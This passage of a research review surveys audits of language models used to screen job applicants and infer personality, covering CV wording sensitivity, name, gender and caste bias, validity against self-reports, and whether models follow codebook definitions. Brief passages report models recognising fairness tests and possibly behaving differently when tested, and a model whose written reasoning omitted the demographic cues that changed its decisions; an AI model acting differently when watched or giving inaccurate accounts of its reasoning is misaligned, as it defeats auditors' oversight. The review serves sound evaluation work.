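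Over-assessment rates depended on the form of the signal. With names alone, they were between 0.10 and 0.12 for all four groups. With awards and associations, the rate was 0.14 for white men and between 0.22 and 0.25 for the other three groups.

### The same qualifications, written differently

Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, tested wording and layout directly. They invented 102 candidates for 17 occupations, based on the skills and tasks in O*NET, a US database of occupations. Each occupation had two qualified candidates, two borderline ones and two underqualified ones. Every candidate had a CV in bullet points and four rewritten versions:

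- a longer one that repeated the same facts in a summary
- one in paragraphs
- one in the polished style of an AI writing tool
- one with the jumbled layout that software can produce when it extracts text from a file

An automatic check threw out five of the 510 CVs because the rewriting had altered the evidence.

The models scored each CV separately, and the CV with the higher score won the comparison. Validity is the share of unequal pairs in which the stronger candidate won. The flip rate here is the share of comparisons whose result changed after Chen and Xiao rewrote both CVs in the same style.

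| System | Validity | Flip rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TF–IDF (word matching) | 0.48 | 5% |
| BM25 (word matching) | 0.49 | 4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.55 | 29% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.56 | 38% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.58 | 46% |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 0.61 | 31% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.64 | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.78 | 30% |

TF–IDF and BM25 are older search methods that compare the words in a CV with those in the job description. Their results are stable because the rewrites kept most of the job's key phrases, but they pick the stronger candidate no more often than chance. The language models pick the stronger candidate more often, but their answers change far more.

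The language models showed no consistent trade-off between validity and flip rate. Chen and Xiao also compared plain prompts with the chat format that some of the models had learned in training. The chat format improved both measures for Llama 3.1. It doubled Gemma's validity, from 0.29 to 0.58, but raised its flip rate from 36% to 46%.

The flip rates include changes from a tie to a one-point lead. About a fifth of the pairs were of equally qualified candidates, where a small change in either score is enough to flip the result. Some flips corrected a mistake. Chen and Xiao do not report how often the result changed when a model scored the same CVs twice, so part of the rate may be ordinary variation between runs. All six language models were small and old by late 2026.

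In another respect, the test understates the problem. Because both CVs in a pair got the same treatment, a model that added five points to any polished CV would not change any result. In real hiring, when only one applicant uses a writing tool, those five points could decide who gets the interview.

### Names, gender and model generations

Economists have run paired tests on human employers for decades, sending the same application under different names and counting the replies. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) recounts a US experiment in which researchers sent more than 83,000 applications, and employers were 2.1 percentage points less likely to contact applicants with distinctively Black names. Some early tests of language models found bias in the same direction. In *You Gotta be a Doctor, Lin* (2024), models chose one of four candidates with comparable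 education and experience, and in one set of results they chose white names most often in most occupations.

Later models often favour Black names instead of white ones. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, asked 14 models to answer yes or no to invented applicants for 6,006 real job postings. The applicants formed 24,024 pairs that differed only in whether the name was Black or white. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, said yes to white names 2.1 percentage points more often. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names, and nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.0 points, though two of those nine results were not significant after a correction for testing many models.

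The results for gender were similar. GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured men by 1.9 points, and 10 of the 12 later models favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. GPT-5.4 mini, from March 2026, had no clear gap on either measure. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to remove bias after the initial training first overshot and then improved. They did not test this, and only one of their models dates from 2023.

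A small gap between groups can also hide many changed decisions. Llama 3.1 8B favoured Black names by 3.0 points, but it gave the two applicants different answers in 3,643 pairs, or 15%. Those two figures imply that the applicant with the Black name got the better answer in about 2,180 pairs and the applicant with the white name in about 1,460.

### Why the audits disagree

Differences between model generations explain only part of the conflict, because the same model can favour women in one task and men in another. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) tested models from 2023 and 2024 on 120 real CVs. Overall, the models were 14% more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same CV, and usually rated her as better qualified. Yet most offered women less pay.

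Keita and colleagues found a similar pay gap in five models, most of them also old. They made a male and a female version of each of 2,484 CVs, and every model gave the male versions a higher average salary estimate, by 1.0% to 2.8%. A salary estimate may partly be a prediction of what employers pay, and employers pay women less on average.

But their female CVs also had different descriptions, such as "people manager" where the male ones might have "technical lead". Keita and colleagues varied these descriptions separately from the names, titles and pronouns on 300 CVs. Where the names, titles and pronouns had a detectable effect, they accounted for between a third and three-fifths of the gap, and the descriptions accounted for the rest.

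Forcing a model to choose between candidates can turn a tiny preference into a large gap. Suppose a model scores a woman's CV 80.1 and a man's identical CV 80.0. If the employer interviews everyone above 70, both get an interview and an audit of interview decisions finds no gap. If the model has to choose one of them, it picks the woman every time.

This fits the findings of *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions* (Rozado, 2025), in which 22 models chose between a CV with a male name and one with a female name. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) reports that nearly all of the models preferred the female names across 70 professions. Rozado (2026) notes in a report for the Manhattan Institute, a US think tank, that the results were closer to parity when models judged the CVs one at a time. When Castleman and colleagues forced models to choose, the models picked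 white men least often overall, but GPT-5 showed almost no difference between groups.

The order of the candidates can distort a comparison too. If an audit always lists the woman second, a model that tends to pick the last candidate will appear to favor women. In Vohra and Ravikiran's ranking test, the estimated effect of being listed first was about twice that of the largest demographic difference, although the data could not establish that position had the larger effect.

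Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether the form of the question could reverse a bias. An earlier study of charitable aid had found that models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking them side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran's test allowed ties, and none of its 36 planned comparisons between groups was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In hiring, applicants with Black names scored 0.05 points higher than those with white names on a scale from 1 to 5, about half the earlier study's figure. The hiring data also ruled out a ranking penalty as large as the earlier study's, but the lending and medical data were too imprecise to do so.

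In one of the researchers' own checks, which used reworded instructions, Black applicants seemed to score 0.32 points lower than white applicants, but the comparison was misleading because the Black applicants had been assigned weaker applications. On the same applications, the difference was 0.01 points.

Models can also recognise a paired test. Vohra and Ravikiran asked models an open question about the purpose of a request containing four identical applications. The models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time, compared with 2% when the applications varied in quality. If a model is more careful when it recognises a test, the simplest paired tests will underestimate its bias, but the study could not check whether recognition changed the answers.

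Realistic details in the prompt can reveal a gap between groups that simple prompts do not. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) told every model not to discriminate, and the gaps were close to zero in simple prompts. After they added Meta's name, location and a description of its culture, Mistral Small's gap in interview rates rose from 2 to 11 percentage points in favour of Black candidates. Removing the phrases about diversity from Meta's description made little difference in the three commercial models they checked.

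In those models, asking for reasoning before the answer removed the gap, but it returned when the prompt included an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 CVs on which Claude Sonnet 4 changed its decision when the demographic signal changed, and found no mention of race or gender in its written reasoning.

Deleting names from CVs would not have solved the problem either, because models also favoured candidates affiliated with Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those affiliated with Georgetown or Emory. Karvonen and Marks had more success changing the models' internal calculations. They found the patterns of activity that distinguished Black from white and male from female applicants, and set them to a neutral midpoint, which kept the gaps below 2.5 points. An employer can do this only with a model whose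 weights are available.

### Caste and dialect

The evidence on caste is also mixed, and there is less of it. Roy and colleagues gave each CV 80 names that combined Indian first names with surnames from either the Scheduled Castes and Tribes, which Indian law protects, or other groups. They found no statistically significant effect on scores or shortlisting. *Invisible Filters* (2025) found no significant effect of caste or region when four models scored Indian interview transcripts, and only small gender effects that did not hold up in further tests. However, Roy and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zaveri and Shah in which models shortlisted names from dominant castes more often.

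In Roy and colleagues' test, scores for the same CV under different names sometimes differed widely. GPT-OSS-120B scored a CV with two qualifications missing 55 under "Pooja Nadar", which the researchers classified as a Scheduled Caste or Tribe name, and 78 under "Pooja Duraisamy". Other pairs differed as much in the opposite direction. The researchers picked out these cases after the test, so these cases are evidence of instability more than of caste bias.

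The four models did show a caste pattern when they invented names for workers in various occupations. Only 8% to 11% of the surnames came from the Scheduled Castes and Tribes, who make up about 29% of the population according to the census figures Roy and colleagues use. So a stereotype can appear in what a model writes without appearing in its scores.

In the paper's parallel test with US names, all 29 significant differences between groups came from Nemotron. For one surgeon's CV, Nemotron's median score was 78 with Hispanic men's names and 85 with South Asian women's names. The introduction nevertheless describes the models as having little or no bias, which is fair for the other three models but not for Nemotron.

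Dialect matters more for a text like Dana's than for a CV, because her way of writing remains even if an employer deletes her name. According to Keita and colleagues, Hofmann and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models suggested less prestigious jobs for people who wrote in African American English. Vohra and Ravikiran cite the same work as finding that models respond more favorably when race is stated explicitly than when it is conveyed indirectly. A test that used only names could miss the effect of dialect. The models in that study are now old, and dialect effects may have changed since then, because name effects have changed direction between model generations.

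Dialect is harder to test than a name. The evaluator has to express the same content in two dialects, and readers may disagree about whether the two versions mean the same thing. An employer might also argue that dialect is relevant to a job that involves writing formal English.

### What invented CVs cannot show

Paired tests need CVs that differ in exactly one respect, and real CVs rarely do. When Castleman and colleagues adapted real software engineers' CVs from Reddit, criterion validity was 0.09 lower on average than with invented CVs, so the figures for invented CVs are probably too high. The models ranked in much the same order.

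Holding everything else fixed also hides some kinds of unfairness. Suppose a model marks applicants down for career breaks, and the women in the pool have had more breaks because they took time off to care for children. A test that swaps only the name gives both versions the same career history and shows no difference, even though the model rejects women at a higher rate than men. The preference for elite universities in the investment test could disadvantage a group in the same way if fewer of its members attended such universities.

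If changing a signal of group membership doesn't change the result, the model may not have detected the signal. Keita and colleagues asked four models to identify the group from the whole CV. The models identified the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions almost every time, but the Native American versions 48% of the time and the white versions 8% of the time. Names also suggest education, income and citizenship, so a difference in results between two names may not be a response to race.

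A paired test can establish that a model prefers the version of Dana's CV with a first-aid certificate, but not whether people with the certificate make better shift supervisors, because the applicants are invented and have no job performance to measure.

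## Agreement with self-reports, expert ratings and later outcomes

To test whether a model estimates traits such as conscientiousness well, evaluators need real people, something those people wrote or said, and independent evidence about their personalities. They can't check scores for invented applicants, who have no actual personality. The Big Five traits are the best-studied case, because psychologists know roughly how much error the questionnaires for them contain.

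In an early study, Peters and Matz (2024) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 infer Big Five traits from Facebook status updates and found small correlations with the users' own questionnaire scores. Marengo, Montag and Settanni (2025), in *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models*, point out that this study did not examine whether a model gave the same scores when run again or whether different models agreed. Later studies have checked both.

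### Interviews about stress

In *Benchmarking Personality Inference in Large Language Models Using Real-World Conversations*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025) used recorded interviews with 555 American adults who had taken part in research on stressful events. Participants described what they had done the day before, a difficult situation in their lives, how they were coping with it, and a recent bad event and a recent good one. The transcripts averaged about 2,950 words. In the same session, 518 of the participants completed a ten-item personality questionnaire with two items per trait.

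Four models then estimated each trait on a scale from 1 to 5. The table lists the correlations between their scores and the self-reports, from *Supplementary Analyses and Materials for Benchmarking Personality Inference in Large Language Models* (2025).

| Trait | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-5 mini | Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek R1 Distill 70B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conscientiousness | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
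| Agreeableness | 0.13 | 0.06 | −0.04 | 0.16 |
| Neuroticism | 0.07 | 0.02 | −0.10 | −0.05 |
| Extraversion | 0.04 | −0.11 | −0.10 | −0.05 |
| Openness | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

With 518 people, each figure has a margin of error of about 0.09. Conscientiousness is the only trait on which all four models did clearly better than chance.

The models' ratings had little to do with how the participants described themselves, and random variation between runs was not the cause. When the researchers scored 50 of the participants three times, shuffling the order of the interview segments, the intraclass correlations ranged from 0.81 for agreeableness to 1.00 for conscientiousness. Three of the models also agreed fairly well with one another, with absolute-agreement correlations of 0.54 to 0.76, so they seem to have responded to much the same things in the transcripts.

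Zhu and colleagues also tried asking the models to reason step by step about the speaker's tone and behaviour before scoring. This did not improve the correlations overall, and agreement between models fell to between 0.11 and 0.34. Llama's conscientiousness scores moved towards the middle of the scale. Their average error fell from 1.41 points to 1.02, but their correlation with the self-reports also fell, from 0.22 to −0.02. Giving everyone a 3 would keep every error to two points or less without distinguishing between people.

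The result was the same when the researchers grouped the scores into low, moderate and high. With the step-by-step prompt, Llama was within one category of the self-report for every participant on three traits, but a model that always answered "moderate" would be too. Cohen's kappa was at most 0.11 for any model and trait.

*Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025), an earlier version of the study, came out in July, before the December journal version. It did not include GPT-5 mini, and it reported kappas below 0.10. Its models chose the correct one of the three categories 14% to 42% of the time, compared with 23% to 49% in the journal version. Both versions give 0.27 as the highest correlation, but that figure is for a single questionnaire item ("tends to be lazy"), not a whole trait. The repeatability figures are also identical, but the July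 version attributes them to GPT-4o mini and the December version to GPT-4.1 mini, so it is unclear which model gave such stable results.

One misjudged participant was a student interviewed during sorority recruitment week at her college. GPT-5 mini rated her 4.5 for extraversion, citing her long days of socialising and talkative style, but she had rated herself 2.0. The model's answer included a warning that recruitment week strongly shapes behaviour, but the score did not reflect it. Zhu and colleagues describe this as confusing a state (how someone behaves at a particular time) with a trait (how they usually behave). A model could make the same mistake with Dana's account of one stocktake. Researchers can test how much a model depends on such subject matter by masking the topical words.

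### What a correlation of 0.3 means for two applicants

Suppose an employer wants to know which of two people is more conscientious. If the model's scores and the questionnaire scores together follow a bell-shaped (bivariate normal) distribution, and the employer picks the two people at random, the chance that the model puts them in the same order as the questionnaire is

$$P = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin(r)}{\pi}$$

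where $r$ is the correlation and the arcsine is in radians. For $r = 0.3$ this is 0.5 + 0.305/3.142, or about 60%. A coin would get 50%.

The task is easier if the two people's questionnaire scores are far apart. The last column of the table is for a pair in which one person scores one standard deviation above the average (about the 84th percentile) and the other scores one standard deviation below it (about the 16th).

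| Correlation | Two random people | One high and one low scorer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | 53% | 56% |
| 0.25 | 58% | 64% |
| 0.30 | 60% | 67% |
| 0.42 | 64% | 74% |
| 0.72 | 76% | 93% |

These percentages assume no ties, and "correct" means only that the model agrees with the questionnaire. With a correlation of 0.3, the model would rank even a clearly organised person below a clearly disorganised one about a third of the time. None of the trait correlations from the stress interviews was that high.

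### Diaries and streams of thought

Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026) report much better results in *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*. They had seven commercial models score the Big Five from speech in which people said whatever came into their heads and from daily video diaries. According to the University of Michigan's *Say what's on your mind, and AI can tell*, the study covered more than 160 people, and the models answered personality questions as each person would. The models' scores agreed with the self-reports about as well as several established benchmarks did, or better. The average of all the models' scores agreed best.

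*Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries* (Ringwald, Taxali and colleagues, 2026) is a follow-up study of the 108 people who had kept video diaries. Each had spent about a minute a day describing the day's most significant event, and the average participant made 15 entries of 120 words. Six models rated the entries for five kinds of psychological problem, including negative emotion, withdrawal from other people and lack of self-control. The participants had rated themselves on the same problems every evening.

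Across people, the average correlation between the models' ratings and the self-ratings was 0.42, and the highest was 0.61, for negative emotion. The models were worse at tracking one person's changes from day to day, with an average correlation of 0.28. The 0.42 is slightly inflated relative to the raw correlations from the stress interviews, because Ringwald and colleagues used a statistical model that estimates each person's underlying average, which removes some of the day-to-day noise.

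Wright and colleagues used self–other agreement as one of their benchmarks. This is the correlation between people's ratings of themselves and ratings of them by someone who knows them well. It is a sensible standard, since nobody expects a friend's description to match a self-description perfectly. According to the university's article, the models often matched self-ratings better than friends or family do. The article also states that the study did not compare the models with friends or family directly, so the comparison relies on figures from other research with other participants.

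A model can predict people's self-reports better than their friends can without being better at judging how they behave. If Dana thinks of herself as organised, she will probably tell stories in which she is organised and also agree that she is organised on a questionnaire. A model that reads her stories can match her questionnaire answers by picking up her view of herself. A colleague who has seen her lose the stock sheets twice would disagree with those answers, and might have a more accurate view of how organised she is.

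### Training the model on labelled people

The models so far were used zero-shot, meaning they had no examples of transcripts with the matching questionnaire scores. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on such examples. In *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models*, Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) used 80% of the same 518 interviews for training and the rest for testing. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini twice with identical settings. They also used a simpler method, which converts each transcript into a list of numbers (an embedding) and fits a regression to them.

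| Trait | GPT-5 mini, zero-shot | Embedding and regression | Fine-tuned, first training | Fine-tuned, second training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conscientiousness | 0.16 | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Agreeableness | 0.07 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Neuroticism | −0.03 | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Extraversion | −0.09 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| Openness | −0.03 | 0.06 | −0.09 | −0.14 |

The improvement is large for conscientiousness and agreeableness. But the test group contained only about 104 people, so when the measured correlation is 0.39, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.21 to 0.54. Zhu and colleagues also tested only one way of dividing the participants.

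A bigger worry is that the sample pools interviews from five studies, of firefighters, people with multiple sclerosis, people who had suffered an injury or trauma, first-year students, and other adults. The interviewers asked each group somewhat different questions. If the groups differ in average conscientiousness, a trained model could learn to recognise a firefighter and return the typical firefighter's score. Its scores would then correlate well with the questionnaire across the whole sample but much less well among firefighters alone, or among people applying for the same warehouse job.

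With one of the embedding methods, the correlation for conscientiousness was highest (0.58) when the regression was trained on only 82 interviews, and lower when it was trained on all 414. This hints that the regression picked up something easy to learn, though Zhu and colleagues suggest that an untuned setting in the regression may explain the result. Correlations calculated within each group would show how much of the success came from telling the groups apart.

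*Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* also found that zero-shot scores performed worst and fine-tuned scores best, in a large sample of written answers to open questions. All the methods had some validity. When the researchers trained models to predict how other people would rate the answers, instead of how the writers rated their own personalities, the average correlation was 0.83, so the models could learn to judge a text much as a human reader would. Predicting a writer's self-report from the text is harder, for human readers as well as for models.

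Fine-tuning is awkward for an employer because somebody has to collect text and questionnaire answers from hundreds of people who resemble the applicants. An applicant could fill in a ten-item questionnaire faster than they could write 250 words about a stocktake, so the employer needs a reason to prefer the text. One possible reason is that applicants can easily see which questionnaire answers an employer would like, though they can also embellish what they write.

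### Why the results differ so much

The studies differ in several ways at once, so it is hard to say which difference matters most.

| Study | Material from each person | Self-report | Correlations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhu and colleagues, GPT-4.1 mini | One interview, about 2,950 words | 10 items, once | 0.02 to 0.25 |
| Marengo and colleagues | Two years of Facebook posts | 10 items, once | 0.13 to 0.23 |
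| Ringwald and colleagues | About 15 diary entries, 1,800 words in all | 81 items, every day | 0.32 to 0.61 |

The amount of text matters when there is little of it. When Zhu and colleagues used only the first 100 words of the interviews, most correlations fell below 0.06. With 1,000 words, they reached about 0.2 for agreeableness and conscientiousness. Dana's 250 words are closer to 100 than to 1,000. But the diaries gave better results than the full interviews with fewer words, so length is not the main explanation.

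Spreading the text over many days probably helps more. A single interview can fall in recruitment week, but fifteen daily diary entries would also cover days outside it. *Evaluating Large Language Model–Derived Outputs as Psychological Measures* (2026) offers some support. It compared a language model's ratings of daily texts with those of a program that counts emotional and other words. For sadness, the correlation was 0.48 on single days and 0.60 for averages over 15 days. For anxiety, it was close to zero in both cases, since averaging can only bring out a pattern that is already in the scores.

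The Facebook study had the longest time span, but its correlations were still small. Marengo and colleagues had GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro score each of 1,214 Italian users ten times for each of two years, and averaged each set of ten scores before comparing it with the self-reports. Combining the two years and the two models raised the correlation for extraversion from 0.18 to 0.23. The two models' scores for the same people correlated at 0.58 to 0.83, so here too the models agreed with each other far more than with the users' self-reports. Facebook posts may contain less about personality than a private diary does, because people write them for an audience.

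The topic of the text seems to matter less than one might expect. In graduate research reported in *The Effect of Prompt Construct Relevance on the Validity*, Li (2026) scored 133 people from chatbot interviews about which occupations interested them. For personality and intellect, but not emotional intelligence, these scores agreed with self-reports about as well as scores from interviews written for those traits. With 133 people, the margin of error on a correlation is about 0.17, so the two kinds of interview could still differ considerably in how well their scores agree with self-reports.

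The timing of the questionnaire also favoured the diaries. Diarists rated the same days they talked about, whereas people in the stress interviews described particular events and then rated themselves in general.

The studies also used different models. Ringwald and colleagues averaged the ratings of six large commercial models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Zhu and colleagues used smaller models and reported each separately. Running the larger models on the stress interviews would show how much this matters. In the 2025 study, Zhu and colleagues also removed punctuation and common words from the transcripts. Standard lists of such words include "not", so "I'm not worried" could become "worried". This cannot explain the weak results, however, because GPT-5 mini did no better in the 2026 study, which kept the transcripts in conversational form.

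Studies that use yes/no labels, such as "extraverted" or "not extraverted", are hard to compare with any of these. If both the model's scores and the questionnaire scores are split at their medians, the formula for sorting two people also gives the share of matching labels. A correlation of 0.3 and an accuracy of 60% can therefore be the same result. Accuracy can also be inflated when one label is much more common than the other, as the 82% agreement between two runs was in the earlier example.

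Zhu and colleagues list an earlier system, trained on labelled data, that reached 88.5% accuracy with yes/no labels on Twitter posts. If the labels were evenly split, this would correspond to a correlation of about 0.94, which is higher than most personality questionnaires allow, given their measurement error. Readers should check how the labels were distributed and whether any text appeared in both the training and test data before accepting that the system judged personality this well.

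Language models may also have been trained on the test data. Much of this research reuses the same few collections of essays and social media posts. If a model's training text included one of these collections and its labels, the model could do well partly through memorization. The stress interviews are not public, so memorization cannot have raised the correlations for them.

### Errors in the reference labels

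A low correlation can result from an unreliable questionnaire as well as from a poor model. The questionnaire in the stress interviews had only two items per trait, and its reliability, measured by how well the two items agreed, ranged from 0.43 for openness to 0.69 for conscientiousness. By Spearman's formula, even a perfect model would be expected to correlate with the conscientiousness score at no more than √0.69, or 0.83. Dividing by this limit raises GPT-4.1 mini's correlation for conscientiousness from 0.25 to 0.30, and the same correction for openness raises it from 0.02 to 0.03. The questionnaire's unreliability therefore explains only a small part of the poor results.

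Marengo and colleagues also made this correction, and they give the corrected correlations in their abstract without labelling them as corrected. The correlation for openness, for example, rises from 0.20 to 0.31. The correction may be too large, because short questionnaires often measure a trait with two deliberately different items, and the agreement between such items understates the reliability of their total score.

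Longer questionnaires reduce this kind of error. In *Language-based personality assessment from life narratives*, Hussain, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained models on life-story interviews with about 1,400 older adults who had answered 240 items, 48 for each trait. By the Spearman–Brown formula, lengthening a scale from two items to 48 of the same quality would raise its reliability from 0.43 to about 0.95.

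More questionnaire items do not help if people misjudge themselves or want to make a good impression. Job applicants have a motive to exaggerate, and a model that perfectly reproduced their self-reports would also reproduce any exaggeration. For this reason, a 360info article on ChatGPT's personality estimates recommends adding ratings by trained human judges.

Experts who judge the same text as the model can make the same mistakes. Suppose recruiters tend to regard fluent writers as conscientious. A model trained on their ratings will learn to do the same, and another model may already have picked up the habit from its training text. Either model will agree closely with the recruiters, even though they all underrate an applicant who is organised but writes awkwardly. The correlation of 0.83 with readers' ratings shows that a model can predict readers' judgments, but it would be just as high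 if those judgments were consistently wrong.

Evidence from a separate source is more convincing. In the diary study, all five of the models' ratings were related to problems that trainee clinical psychologists had recorded when they interviewed the participants. The interviews took place before the diaries began, so the diary entries could not have influenced the clinicians.

### Emotions, diagnoses and job interviews

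Wright and colleagues also found that the models' personality scores were related to participants' emotions, stress and social behaviour, and to whether they had received a mental health diagnosis or treatment. These findings make it less likely that the scores reflect only how participants talk.

Some of these associations are limited evidence of a model's ability to profile people, because it can find them without detecting any lasting traits. For example, someone who writes a diary entry about an awful day at work will probably also report stress that day. The university's article lists harder cases, such as relationships, education, health and career success, as open questions. An employer would mainly want to know about career success.

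A 2025 field experiment on hiring used AI to interview applicants, not to evaluate them. The economists Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel worked with a recruitment firm filling customer-service jobs in the Philippines. They randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made the hiring decisions in every group, using their evaluations of the interviews and a standardised language test.

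Compared with human-led interviews, AI-led interviews increased job offers by 12%, the number of people who started work by 18%, and the number still employed after 30 days by 17%, measured across all applicants. Because the last two increases are nearly equal, people who started work after an AI interview were about as likely to stay for 30 days as those who started after a human one, so the firm hired more people without an obvious loss of quality.

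Transcripts of the interviews suggest one reason is that the AI interviewer drew out more information relevant to the job, which gave the human recruiter better material to judge. The experiment is good evidence for letting AI ask the questions, but the AI did not score anyone's personality or decide who got an offer. Dana's employer therefore cannot use it to judge whether a conscientiousness score of 72 predicts how well she would run a shift.

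## Whether the model applies the theory it is given

The prompt for Dana's application describes conscientiousness as being organised, responsible and self-disciplined. A model that gives her 72 may have found signs of these qualities in what she wrote. Or it may have relied on the everyday meaning of "conscientiousness", on a link between her topic, stocktaking, and careful people, or on a stereotype of warehouse staff. Any of these can produce the same score, so we can't tell from the score which one the model used.

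Suppose the employer decides that good supervisors report their own mistakes, and rewrites the definition of conscientiousness to include this. Applying the new definition would change some applicants' scores. But if the model relies on the everyday meaning of the word, it will return much the same scores as before, and the employer will wrongly believe that they measure something new.

Pita (2026), in *Correct codes for the wrong reasons?*, calls an instrument theory-naive if it reaches its labels without checking what the theory requires. Such an instrument can still agree with human experts when its shortcut gives the same answer as the theory, or when the experts take the same shortcut. Pita cites a study in which ChatGPT and human raters judged romantic attraction from transcripts of speed dates. Their ratings correlated with each other at 0.21 to 0.35, but only at about 0.12 with whether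 the daters had exchanged contact details. Both took negative wording as a sign of rejection, although in these transcripts it weakly predicted attraction.

Pita also discusses work by Ashwin and colleagues, who had four models apply nineteen codes written by sociologists to 2,407 interviews with Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts. For ten of the codes, the errors varied with interviewees' characteristics, such as whether they were refugees. A smaller model trained on the sociologists' labels showed this pattern for only one code, so the difficulty of the task does not explain the pattern. The researchers did not establish what the language models were responding to instead of the codes.

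### Renaming and reordering the definitions

Social scientists who label texts usually work from a codebook, a set of written definitions and rules for when each label applies. Codebooks can define the same label differently. One project on US protests counts rallies in support of a person or cause, while another coding scheme excludes them from its "protest" category. A model that relies on the ordinary meaning of "protest" would give both projects the same labels, and at least one project would get the wrong ones.

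Halterman and Keith (2024), in *Codebook LLMs*, devised tests for this problem. Three of them change how the codebook presents its definitions without changing the definitions. Suppose Dana writes that she listed every shelf, had each one counted twice and stayed until the totals matched. The model has to choose the trait her text shows most clearly.

| Codebook | Name for "orderly, self-disciplined" | Name for "sociable, assertive" | Correct answer for Dana |
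| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Conscientiousness |
| Entries in reverse order | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Conscientiousness |
| Neutral names | Label 1 | Label 2 | Label 1 |
| Swapped names | Extraversion | Conscientiousness | Extraversion |

If the model still answers "conscientiousness" after the swap, it has followed the name rather than the definition. One answer could be due to chance, so an evaluator needs to test many texts.

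Passing the reordering test proves little on its own, because a model that ignored the codebook completely would always pass, but failing it is more informative. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models on sorting news reports into 15 kinds of political action. Under the codebook's subtle rules, an activist who announces a hunger strike is making a threat, one who stages it is protesting, and one who ends it after negotiations is yielding.

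Detailed codebooks raised the models' average F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is lowered by both missed cases and false ones, from 0.46 with category names alone to 0.63 with definitions, examples and rules for difficult cases. But in a test on 312 cases, reversing the order of the entries in the detailed codebook changed 21.2% of the labels. As with the changes of date, overall accuracy hardly changed, going from 61.9% to 62.5%.

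With neutral names, the models scored 0.52 using the detailed codebook but only 0.15 when the prompt had labelled examples and no full definitions, so the definitions helped. With swapped names, the score with the detailed codebook fell to 0.08. Telling the models to reason step by step raised it only to 0.15, and they often kept the original label.

He and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from the renaming results. Their prompts still contained some of the original names in the instructions and definitions, and the swapped version also kept the original examples of how to answer, so the models received conflicting guidance. The researchers did not give the same task to people, who might also make mistakes if they had to label descriptions of tidy shelves "extraversion". All four models were small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

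Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, counted what a model did when it failed the swap. If $\ell_j$ is the original name for definition $d_j$, the swapped codebook is

$$\mathcal{D}_\pi = \{(\ell_{\pi(j)}, d_j)\}, \qquad \pi(j) \ne j$$

so that every definition gets another one's name. For a text that fits $d_j$, the answer $\ell_{\pi(j)}$ follows the definition and $\ell_j$ keeps the original label. The table gives the results for Mistral-7B, a small older model, averaged over ten different swaps. The last column is the share of answers that would follow the definition if the model picked labels at random.

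| Texts | Labels | Followed the definition | Kept the original label | Did neither | Random guess |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US protest reports | 8 | 10.8% | 55.8% | 33.5% | 12.5% |
| Political violence in Pakistan | 12 | 12.9% | 20.9% | 66.2% | 8.3% |
| Party manifestos | 49 | 3.2% | 30.3% | 66.5% | 2.0% |

The model followed the swapped definitions about as often as random guessing would, but on two of the three sets of texts, most of its answers matched neither the definition nor the original label. The swap therefore caused other errors besides a reliance on the familiar names, so the test understates how much the model uses a definition when its name fits.

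Fine-tuning made the two models that Mishra and colleagues trained better at the ordinary task, but it also made them keep the original label 5 to 29 percentage points more often after a swap. They followed the new definitions clearly more often in only one of six cases, by 2 points. So the higher correlations with questionnaires for the fine-tuned personality models in the previous section don't show that those models had learned what conscientiousness means. An employer who changed the definition after training could still get scores for the old one.

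Labelled examples in the prompt had a similar effect. Showing the model the most similar texts from a labelled collection greatly improved accuracy on two of the tasks. But copying the most common label among those texts, without a language model, achieved 74% to 93% of the gain. An employer who adds past applicants' answers and scores to the prompt may therefore get ratings that resemble the old ones because the new answers resemble the old answers. When the researchers relabelled the examples to match the swapped definitions, the models followed the new definitions much more often. Anyone who revises a definition should therefore revise the examples too.

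In another test, which avoids misleading names, Halterman and Keith added a rule that a category does not apply if the text mentions an elephant, and they added a remark about elephants to the text. The model should drop the label only when both additions are present. The two models they tested did poorly. Mistral-7B also failed to apply a real exclusion rule. The codebook for party manifestos excludes education from the "welfare" category, but the model put a call for more education funding there. In one comparison, Mistral-7B did better with category names alone than with names and definitions.

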